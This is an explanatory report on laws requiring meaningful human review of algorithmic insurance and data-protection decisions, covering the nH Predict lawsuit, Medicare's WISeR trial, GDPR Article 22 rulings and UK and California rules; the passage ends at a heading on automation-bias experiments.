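Suppose a woman is recovering from a broken hip and nH Predict has forecast a stay of 17 days. On day 17, a physician reads in her file that she can walk a short distance with a frame. Her own doctor recommends another week because she lives alone and still needs daily therapy. The physician knows that managers want stays to match the forecasts, and denies the extra week.

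Under a sole-basis rule, the insurer could argue that her walking was a second basis for the decision. A regulator would have to adopt the substantive reading of "sole basis" and then prove that nothing in the record could have changed the result.

Under the Medicare Advantage rules, the insurer must be able to justify the denial by Medicare's criteria and her own circumstances. A length-of-stay target is not a coverage criterion. If the insurer based the denial on the target, it broke the rules even if the physician read every page.

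Unlike the laws in Arizona and Utah, the rules don't expressly require independent judgement. An insurer could therefore argue that a physician who considers the required material and cites a genuine Medicare criterion has complied, whatever the managers wanted. That argument has some force in borderline cases, where a physician under no pressure might also have denied coverage. It is weak if the insurer penalised physicians for disagreeing, because the patient's history and her doctor's advice then couldn't have affected the decision in the way the rules require.

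The main difficulty is proof, because a pressured physician and an independent one can write the same denial letter, with the same correct citations.

Comparing the dates of denials with the forecasts wouldn't settle the matter either. Coordinators use the forecast to choose review dates, so denials would cluster somewhat around the predicted discharge date even if physicians reviewed cases independently. Physicians may also defer to a forecast without pressure from managers, a tendency studied in the experiments on automation bias.

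Better evidence would include notes that cite the forecast as a reason, as in Walter's case, as well as performance targets and records of how staff who departed from the forecast were treated. Patients can seldom get this evidence. The plaintiffs allege that employees refused to release nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary, which UnitedHealth denies. An appeal is unlikely to uncover the evidence, because the reviewer decides whether the patient needs the care and has no reason to investigate how the insurer reached its decision.

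The rules also require a professional to review a case when the insurer expects to deny it, but they don't stop a manager from pressing coordinators to refer more cases. The extra referrals may do limited harm if the physicians reviewing them are truly independent, but they become denials if the physicians aren't.

### A written promise that clinicians would decide

Because following a forecast was not itself grounds for a lawsuit, the patients brought seven claims against UnitedHealth under state law. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of them in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* issued on February 13, 2025.

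Tunheim held that the Medicare Act displaces state law on any subject that federal Medicare standards already cover. The patients' dismissed claims included insurance bad faith and breaches of state laws that require reasonable, individualised decisions. To rule on these claims, the court would have had to judge whether UnitedHealth's methods were reasonable, a subject the federal rules already cover. Because those rules are detailed, Tunheim found no gap for state law to fill.

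The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the implied contractual duty of good faith. They depend on a promise in UnitedHealth's coverage documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. Tunheim reasoned that a court could decide, without applying Medicare's standards, whether the company kept this promise. The claims resemble those in the Cigna case, where the judge also relied on a written promise about who would decide.

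UnitedHealth's promise is looser than Cigna's in one respect, since "clinical services staff" presumably includes nurses and physiotherapists. But UnitedHealth also says the decisions depend on "the appropriateness of care and service". The patients could argue that a clinician who denies care to meet a target has broken that part of the promise. UnitedHealth's simplest defence is that its medical directors made every denial themselves, as its witnesses say.

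People must usually complete Medicare's four levels of appeal before they sue. None of the plaintiffs had done so, which would normally have ended the case. Tunheim waived the requirement because the plaintiffs alleged that some patients had suffered worse injuries or died after losing coverage, and that UnitedHealth had made the appeals process futile through repeated denials and late payments. As in the Cigna ruling, the court was not deciding whether the allegations were true.

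UnitedHealth asked him to reconsider. In June 2025 he refused, but clarified that the patients could sue only over breaches of the terms in the coverage documents.

### The fight over documents

UnitedHealth then proposed to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The parties would gather evidence about the wider group only if those plaintiffs' claims survived. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected the plan in an *Order* (2025) dated September 8. She found that evidence about the individual claims overlapped with evidence about the wider group, and that separating the two could force the parties to argue the case twice.

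The wider search matters because the plaintiffs allege a systematic practice. A few patient files might show only that physicians signed the denials and cited plausible reasons. Company-wide targets and training materials could show what UnitedHealth expected of those physicians.

On March 9, 2026, Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce much of this material, including:

- policies and training documents for nursing-facility reviews since 2017
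- documents on the purpose and design of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- projected savings on post-hospital care from the purchase of naviHealth
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care
- documents from the company's internal AI Review Board about its oversight of nH Predict

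She did not require the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the software. This follows from the remaining claims, under which UnitedHealth broke its promise if nH Predict replaced the clinicians and kept it if they ignored the software, regardless of how accurate the forecasts were. The lawsuit may therefore end without establishing how accurate nH Predict is.

Elkins also left open whether UnitedHealth uses the software to make coverage decisions, calling that a question for later in the case. The pay and disciplinary records are probably the plaintiffs' best chance of proving that staff had to follow the forecast.

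UnitedHealth had produced about 55,000 pages by February. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company asked for more time to comply with the March order, citing the volume of records, and that the judge gave it until April 29. The company later got a further short extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose.

### The latest dispute is about money

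The patients argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they overpaid for their insurance because the company did not provide the review process it had promised. This theory would let them claim compensation without proving that each patient needed more days in a nursing facility.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. The doctrine generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator, and Medicare Advantage insurers submit their pricing to CMS. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had known about their theory since 2023 and had waited too long. They also said they would need evidence of what it had disclosed to regulators, because the doctrine might not protect a practice that regulators never saw.

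The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins allowed the defence on September 1. UnitedHealth added it to its answer three days later. Elkins has not decided whether the defence is valid. A valid defence could defeat the overpayment claim even if the patients prove that software made the decisions. The patients have also asked for other compensation and for an order requiring the company to change its practices.

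The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other members. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave them until December 31 to request this and set December 6, 2027 as the trial-ready date. In September, Elkins extended the plaintiffs' expert evidence deadline by a month and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so a trial before 2028 is unlikely.

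## Medicare's WISeR trial: human sign-off under a financial incentive

In the WISeR trial, which Medicare began in 2026, private technology companies assess doctors' requests for treatment and earn money only when a refusal stands. Published federal rules create this incentive to refuse care, whereas it is still disputed whether UnitedHealth pressed its reviewers to do so. The main safeguard for patients is that a clinician must review each refusal, but that clinician works for the company.

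The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) is a trial in traditional Medicare, in which the federal government pays for care directly, so the Medicare Advantage rules described earlier don't apply. Prior authorization is routine in Medicare Advantage but rare in traditional Medicare, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

### From request to decision

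According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the trial runs from January 1, 2026 to the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One company reviews requests in each state. The first 13 services include epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for wounds and kyphoplasty, an operation for spinal fractures. CMS chose services with published coverage criteria and a history of suspected fraud or overuse, and excluded emergency care.

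A request goes through these steps:

1. The doctor's office sends the request and supporting records to the company, or to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which forwards them.
2. The company uses software and clinical staff to compare the request with Medicare's coverage criteria.
3. If the request meets the criteria, the company approves it for 120 days. CMS wants software to do this automatically wherever possible.
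4. If the request seems to fall short, one of the company's clinicians reviews it before the company refuses.
5. The company normally answers within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
6. After a refusal, the doctor may resubmit the request any number of times, and may ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition.

Doctors can't appeal the refusal itself. They can appeal only after they treat the patient, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. Before treating, they must also warn the patient that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill therefore can't get an appeal, and the only option is another request.

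Doctors may also skip prior authorization and treat the patient first. The regional contractor then holds the claim while the company reviews the records, and the doctor may not be paid.

### What the clinician must do before a refusal

CMS describes the human step in several ways, some stricter than others. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS states that refusals "cannot be performed solely by technology", which is the language of a sole-basis rule. In another answer, it promises that any recommendation against coverage will come from a licensed clinician, "not a machine". If that were a binding rule, it would resemble the Texas committee's draft, which barred software from recommending denials.

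The guide for the companies is less strict than that promise. Before refusing, a company must have a clinician "conduct a medical review of the request and confirm" that it doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. This review duty very likely rules out batch sign-off (workflow B), because nobody can medically review a request without opening it. But "confirm" suggests that the clinician may start from the software's answer. The guide doesn't require independent judgement, so, like most state laws, it leaves unclear whether workflow C, where the employer expects agreement, is allowed.

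A company may also refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient documentation. The guide doesn't say whether a clinician must check those refusals, although CMS tells the public that a clinician reviews every one.

### How a refusal earns money

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert. For each refusal that qualifies, the formula is:

*payment* = *benchmark* × (1 − *discount*) × 25% × *quality multiplier*

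The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when it pays for that service in that area. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so companies don't earn money for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score for accuracy, timeliness and other measures.

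Suppose the benchmark for a back injection is $1,000 and the discount is 10%. A company with a good quality score earns $225 for refusing the injection and nothing for approving it. If nothing offset this, the company would earn that $225 even when the request it refused was valid.

CMS does offset the companies' financial incentive to deny requests. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists clinician review, audits, appeal rights and a limit of one payment per patient for each service. A company loses its $225 if the doctor wins approval by resubmitting within 120 days, or if a later appeal succeeds. It also pays to handle every resubmission. CMS can withhold payment from a company that performs badly or remove it from the trial.

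The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent because it reduces a company's payments by at most 10%, however many refusals were wrong. Suppose a company rightly refuses 100 injections and earns $22,500. It then wrongly refuses another 100, doctors overturn 60 of those, and its quality score falls to the lowest band. For the 140 refusals that stand, it earns 140 × $225 × 0.9, or $28,350, which is $5,850 more than it would have earned without the wrong refusals.

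The cost of reviewing requests may deter the company more. If a clinician's review costs $50, reviewing the 100 extra refusals and 60 resubmissions costs $8,000, and the company loses money overall. But if the service costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, the extra income rises to $58,500 while the reviews cost about the same. The incentive to refuse is therefore greatest for expensive treatments, and for borderline cases in which an auditor is unlikely to call the refusal wrong.

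By contrast, CMS pays the regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims based on what their reviews cost, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

### The first months

The most detailed figures come from government records that the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained by suing CMS. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One, Virtix Health in Washington state, denied more requests than it approved. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 8% of requests in 2024.

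That comparison overstates the difference, because CMS picked services it already suspected doctors of overusing, and some refusals may have been for missing paperwork. The 25% rate is also the same for all six companies, so it can't by itself explain why Virtix refused so many. EFF's account includes no totals for resubmissions or appeals, which would help show how many refusals were wrong. CMS has acknowledged planning for a change in the number of appeals.

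Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. The table combines Hanson's Newsweek report on those letters, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, with TechTarget's list of the companies, *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*.

| State | Company | Problem CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days (February 6) |
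| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline (February 20) |
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients (February 27) |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable "denial patterns" (March 17) |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter in the released records |
| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter in the released records |

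One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report that EFF published. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which Hanson also cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited.

The companies mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said its faults were technical and hadn't affected clinical review.

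CMS defends the trial as protection against harmful and wasteful treatment. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). Government advisers had also flagged kyphoplasty as overused. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running the trial, said it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". He also acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

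Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. That figure excludes requests the company considers unsupported, so it doesn't show how many requests Humata refuses.

### Which problems come from the software

Much of the burden comes from prior authorization itself. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours each quarter for a back injection. This year he made the trip twice for one injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval. Hospitals have added staff to handle the paperwork. Entirely human review would impose the same kind of burden, though perhaps less of it.

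The missing letters, closed portals and late payments come from a rushed launch and ordinary administrative software. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned CMS that its system was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready. Medicare's own computers add to the delay because they can take 24 to 36 hours to create the tracking number a doctor needs for billing.

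The complaints most likely to involve AI are about misread medical records. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the spinal procedure because of numbness. An Arizona doctor's patient needed an injection in the neck, but the refusal was about the middle of the back. Either software that garbled the record or a careless person could explain both doctors' accounts. Friese told KFF Health News he hadn't heard of the software making things up.

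If the doctors are right about their records, the clinician whose review was required either missed the error or made it. Either way, the company could truthfully report that a human had reviewed the refusal.

### The lawsuit for records about the tools

On January 29, 2026, EFF asked CMS for its agreements with the companies, any audits, and any tests of the software for accuracy, bias and hallucinations (invented or garbled information). Healthcare Dive reported that CMS acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF sued. In its complaint of March 25, EFF (2026) argued that the public couldn't judge whether the trial had adequate safeguards against wrongful denials.

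The lawsuit has revealed a good deal about how the trial operates. On September 8, EFF published about 1,000 pages of records, including contracts, status reports and the guide to quality scores. It released more than 800 further pages on October 27 (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). But according to EFF, little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on.

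Each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, Friese said in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. Patients with the same condition could therefore get different answers in Texas and Oklahoma, even though one regional contractor handles Medicare claims in both states.

Congress may end the trial before the public learns much more. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. Democrats then forced a vote on repeal, which the Senate rejected along party lines on July 16 (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on WISeR funding in June, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on December 11, 2026, and Hanson notes that opponents could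 try to add a ban to its replacement.

### Who employs the reviewer

A rule about who must sign a refusal doesn't restrict who employs that person or what the employer gains from the refusal. A WISeR company can influence clinicians' decisions without telling them to refuse, because it chooses whom to hire, how many cases they must finish in a day and what the software shows them. For instance, it could pay for software that is very good at finding missing documents and spend nothing on finding evidence that supports approval.

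Under a ban like Nebraska's on rewarding reviewers for denials, a clinician on a fixed salary may still work for a company whose revenue depends on denials. No one has yet shown that WISeR's payment formula changed a clinician's decision, and the CMS letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care.

Ordinary insurers also save money when they refuse care, but they may have to pay for any care patients need as a result. Dorota Gribbin, a New Jersey physician, said one of her patients went to hospital for more expensive care while waiting for approval of a back procedure. An ordinary insurer would have paid that hospital bill, but under WISeR Medicare pays it, and CMS's formula does not reduce the company's earnings for costs that follow a refusal.

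Without review, traditional Medicare has the opposite problem, because it pays doctors for each service and so rewards them for ordering more. Its regional contractors earn nothing extra for finding waste, and they review only a small percentage of claims before payment. WISeR companies receive a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to review requests more closely, but only to find grounds for refusal.

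CMS could instead pay a fixed fee for each review, whatever the outcome, which would remove the reward for refusing but might encourage hasty work. Or it could keep the current formula and fine companies for each wrong refusal. If only one wrong refusal in ten were discovered, the fine in the injection example would have to exceed $2,025, nine times the $225 fee, to make refusing a valid request unprofitable on average. Companies facing fines that large might approve almost every doubtful request, including some for treatments CMS set up the trial to stop.

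## European and British data-protection law: decisions "based solely on automated processing"

European courts have ruled on whether a token human step satisfies a sole-basis rule. No US court has yet answered that question for the state coverage laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers lenders, employers and public bodies as well as insurers, and the leading cases concern a credit score and drivers who lost their Uber accounts.

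### What Article 22 prohibits and allows

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its leading ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing of personal data, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples of such decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. European regulators' guidelines add decisions that affect access to health services.

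The text is not limited to unfavourable decisions, so it could cover the automatic approvals in workflow E, which the US state laws mostly do not regulate.

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean that an organisation may automate until somebody objects. The CJEU instead called it "a prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not the person invokes it. There are three exceptions:

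- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Health data and other sensitive data have stricter conditions. An organisation may base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have safeguards in place. A European health insurer would have to meet these conditions to have software refuse treatment based on a medical record.

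Even when an exception applies, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 lists these rights for decisions based on contract or consent, and the CJEU held that any law authorising automated decisions must provide at least these rights.

Human review therefore has two legal roles, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British law from London's local-government technology office. Review before a decision determines whether the decision is "solely automated", and review afterwards is a safeguard for the person affected. If an organisation puts a reviewer in place before the decision, the ban does not apply, but the organisation also no longer has to offer the person an Article 22 review afterwards.

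### The regulators' test for real involvement

The regulators' guidelines, drafted in 2017 and finalised in February 2018, require human involvement to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. When a person requests a review afterwards, the reviewer must also assess anything that person adds, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of the 2017 draft, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

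Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if the physician reviewing it is free to reject the software's recommendation but never opens the file, and so hasn't considered the data. The same applies if a junior employee reads every page but has no authority to depart from the recommendation. The guidelines don't bind courts, however, and they don't specify how to recognise when a reviewer has formal authority but can't use it in practice.

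### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

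The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

On December 7, 2023, the CJEU ruled that it could. It worked through the three conditions:

1. "Decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
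2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, which nobody disputed.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score as the decision and did not examine how carefully anyone at the bank considered the application. No person took part in the calculation, so a later human step at the bank could not take the score outside Article 22.

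The court wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because lenders generally don't know how the score works. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, after the ruling, the credit agency must comply with Article 22, not just the lender.

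The result depended on the finding about how banks used the scores, as a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. If banks regularly lent to people with low scores, the same calculation might count only as advice. The CJEU set no percentage and did not decide how much human review is enough. A high refusal rate alone doesn't prove reliance on the scores, since a bank that studied every application independently might turn down the same people.

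The ruling didn't make credit scoring illegal either. A German statute might authorise SCHUFA's scores, although the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

### Uber: two reviewers and a "purely symbolic act"

Eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at what human reviewers had done. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first flagged suspicious activity using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to analyse other facts as well. *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of an earlier case about such closures, adds that both employees had to agree.

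On paper, this review is stronger than most of the US state laws require. Uber said that a lower court had accepted it as human review. But on April 4, 2023, the appeal court ruled for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. There was no evidence that it had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before making a final decision.

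The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible. An interview is a rough indicator of such intervention. It lets the driver supply facts that the software lacks, but an employee can hold one after making up their mind, and a careful reviewer could reach an independent decision from the trip records alone.

The ruling matters most for how it treated proof. The drivers couldn't see what happened in the risk team's office in Kraków, so the court expected Uber to explain it. This fits the general GDPR principle that organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance. Uber maintained that its process included "meaningful human review" and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in specific circumstances.

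### Workflows B and C, by analogy

The GDPR doesn't govern the US coverage decisions described earlier, so it applies to them only by analogy. The analogy is useful because Nebraska's "sole basis" and Europe's "based solely" raise the same question about what a human reviewer has to contribute.

In workflow B, a physician approves 60 denials from a list without opening the files. Under the regulators' test, these are solely automated decisions because the physician has considered none of the patients' records. Under the Uber ruling, the insurer would struggle to show that the approval was more than symbolic. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the list itself would probably count as the decision if physicians approved almost everything on it. All three approaches support the substantive reading of "sole basis".

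Cigna's defence is that its medical directors check the billing codes against the coverage policy. That check would satisfy the regulators' test only if the codes and the policy were all the relevant data, but the patient's medical record is usually relevant too.

In workflow C, the physician reads the file but the employer expects agreement. For the patient with a broken hip whose forecast stay was 17 days, the physician has considered the relevant data, so the remaining question is whether the physician has the authority to change the decision. A physician whose employer penalises disagreement can formally grant another week, but arguably lacks that authority in practice. Following the Uber ruling, a court could ask the insurer how its physicians had influenced decisions. The insurer could answer, for example, by identifying patients whose cover they had extended beyond the forecast.

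Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a court might not need to ask what the physician was thinking. Suppose an insurer reviews 1,000 patients on their forecast discharge dates and stops paying for 980 of them. A court might conclude that the forecast settles "almost all cases" and is itself the decision. That argument would be much weaker if the insurer stopped paying for only 600. Even 980 could mean only that the forecasts were accurate.

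Who makes the software also matters. The CJEU's concern about a gap in protection depended on SCHUFA and the bank being separate organisations. The closest US parallel is naviHealth supplying forecasts to an unrelated insurer. Cigna runs PxDx itself, so a patient could ask one company about both the software and the decision. A court might still extend the ruling to a single company, because the CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly before it considered the gap.

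This approach could also apply to decisions that a person reviews carefully. A physician in workflow D might genuinely review each case but rely heavily on good software and agree with it nearly every time. If a European court treated the software's recommendation as the decision, the insurer would still need the patient's explicit consent or a suitable law.

### Britain's change from a ban to safeguards

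After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones, which took full effect on February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test requires considering how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. That resembles the CJEU's concern with how much the score determined the outcome, but in Britain it is only one factor.

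The larger change is that organisations may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means, provided that they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data. If a significant decision is based even partly on health data, the organisation needs explicit consent, or a contractual or legal reason combined with a substantial public interest. A British lender can therefore automate loan refusals much more freely than a health insurer can automate denials based on medical records.

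Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill removed people's existing protection for every decision that doesn't use sensitive data. Under the new system, people mostly have to request human review, which helps those who know they can ask and have the energy to do so. If requests are as rare as appeals in Medicare Advantage, most automated decisions will never get human review.

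On the other hand, the Act reduces the incentive to pretend that a person decided. Under a ban, a nominal reviewer can determine whether a system is lawful. The British rules let an organisation admit to full automation if it provides the safeguards, so a nominal reviewer would spare it only from providing them, at least when no sensitive data is involved.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that declare a particular arrangement meaningful or not. They could rule out batch sign-off, or approve a cursory check. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on March 31, 2026.

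A separate provision on the intelligence services sets a formal test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" it. Decisions signed off in a batch would not count as entirely automated, because the person approving the list could have rejected it. Legislators used a different test, "meaningful human involvement", for other organisations, which is a good argument that a mere opportunity to intervene isn't enough under the general rule.

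### The EU's proposed amendments

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its draft would restate Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It would also let them treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would make the contract exception easier to use, but the draft kept the word "solely" without settling how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule.

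The proposal isn't law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament still had to agree its own before final negotiations could begin (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### California's definition

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions define human involvement in more detail than the British Act. They are separate from the state's law on insurers' coverage decisions, and businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The regulations apply to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the software's output to decide without human involvement.

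To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision. They must analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This test closely resembles the European regulators' test, but it is part of a binding regulation and explicitly requires the reviewer to understand the software's output. If the reviewer does not meet this test, the business may still use the software but has duties such as giving people notice.

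The table applies each test to the two difficult workflows. It shows only whether the human step would take the decision outside the rule, not which organisations each law covers.

| Test | What the human step needs | B: batch sign-off | C: agreement expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines | Authority, competence and consideration of all relevant data | Not enough | Not enough if the reviewer can't really disagree |
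| SCHUFA reasoning | An outcome that doesn't depend strongly on the software | Probably not enough | Probably not enough if the outcome almost always follows the software |
| UK general rule | "Meaningful" involvement | Very likely not enough | Unclear |
| UK intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | Enough | Enough |
| California privacy regulations | Understanding, analysis of relevant information and authority | Not enough | Not enough if the authority exists only on paper |

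### Can an organisation leave the rule by adding a reviewer?

Critics argue that a threshold based on "solely" encourages organisations to add a person who changes nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without showing what the human does. They expect the vast majority of AI systems to fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who calls human oversight policies "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

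*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. In February 2025, the CJEU held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of how the automated process used their data. Her claim to that explanation would have been much weaker if an employee's review had taken the decision outside Article 22.

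In the Uber litigation, the Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit because an algorithm may be crucial to a decision even when a person formally makes it. Austria's data-protection authority took a broader view in 2020 and granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

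The formal reading of "sole basis" gives little protection because a required signature can satisfy it without effective human review. The reading is tempting because no decision can be issued without the signature, which can therefore look like real involvement. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call such an approval a "gate", however routine it is, but they add that the person giving it also needs the information, ability and authority to make the role effective.

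Courts and regulators have largely answered the simplest form of the objection, that a company can avoid the rules by having a person sign off on automated decisions. A signature alone does not count as human involvement under the European regulators' test or California's definition, and very likely does not under the British one. The SCHUFA ruling also makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by leaving the last step to another company. After the Uber ruling, an organisation that relies on human review should expect to have to prove what its reviewers did.

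European and British data-protection law has not solved the problem of a reviewer who reads the file, is free to disagree and still defers to the software. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form a judgement independently and those who form it through the software's output. A physician who reads the record before seeing the recommendation may be in the first group, and one who starts from a software summary may be in the second. Both could meet a test based on authority and access to data. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unequal Uncertainty* that laws which depend on human involvement may be inadequate if that involvement doesn't protect people in practice.

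Enforcement is also slow and depends on people suspecting that something is wrong. Uber closed the drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2020, and the drivers won in 2023 with support from a union and a campaign group. Someone who receives a letter saying that a specialist reviewed their case has less reason to sue. If the right to information also depends on proving that the decision was automated, they may need the company's records to prove that they are entitled to see those records.

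Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to add a nominal reviewer by making some duties apply whenever software is used in a decision, whatever the human's role. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach, under which people can get an explanation even when a person makes the final decision. An organisation that owes an explanation either way gains less from adding a nominal reviewer. British law already works partly like this. According to LOTI, many decisions outside Article 22 still carry duties of transparency and human review under other rules.

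## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Rules that rely on human review assume that the reviewer will notice a wrong recommendation and reverse it. A law can give the reviewer access to the file and authority to disagree, but neither protects the patient if the reviewer misses the error. Experiments show that reviewers catch many errors, miss a substantial share and sometimes overrule software that was right.

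Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It produces two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. Suppose the back-pain patient's record mentions cancer. A physician who reads this but still follows the software's recommendation to refuse the scan makes a commission error. One who never looks for it because the software didn't flag it makes an omission error. Most of the recent experiments measure commission errors, so they provide less evidence about what reviewers miss when software summarises a file for them.

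### Physicians who receive wrong advice

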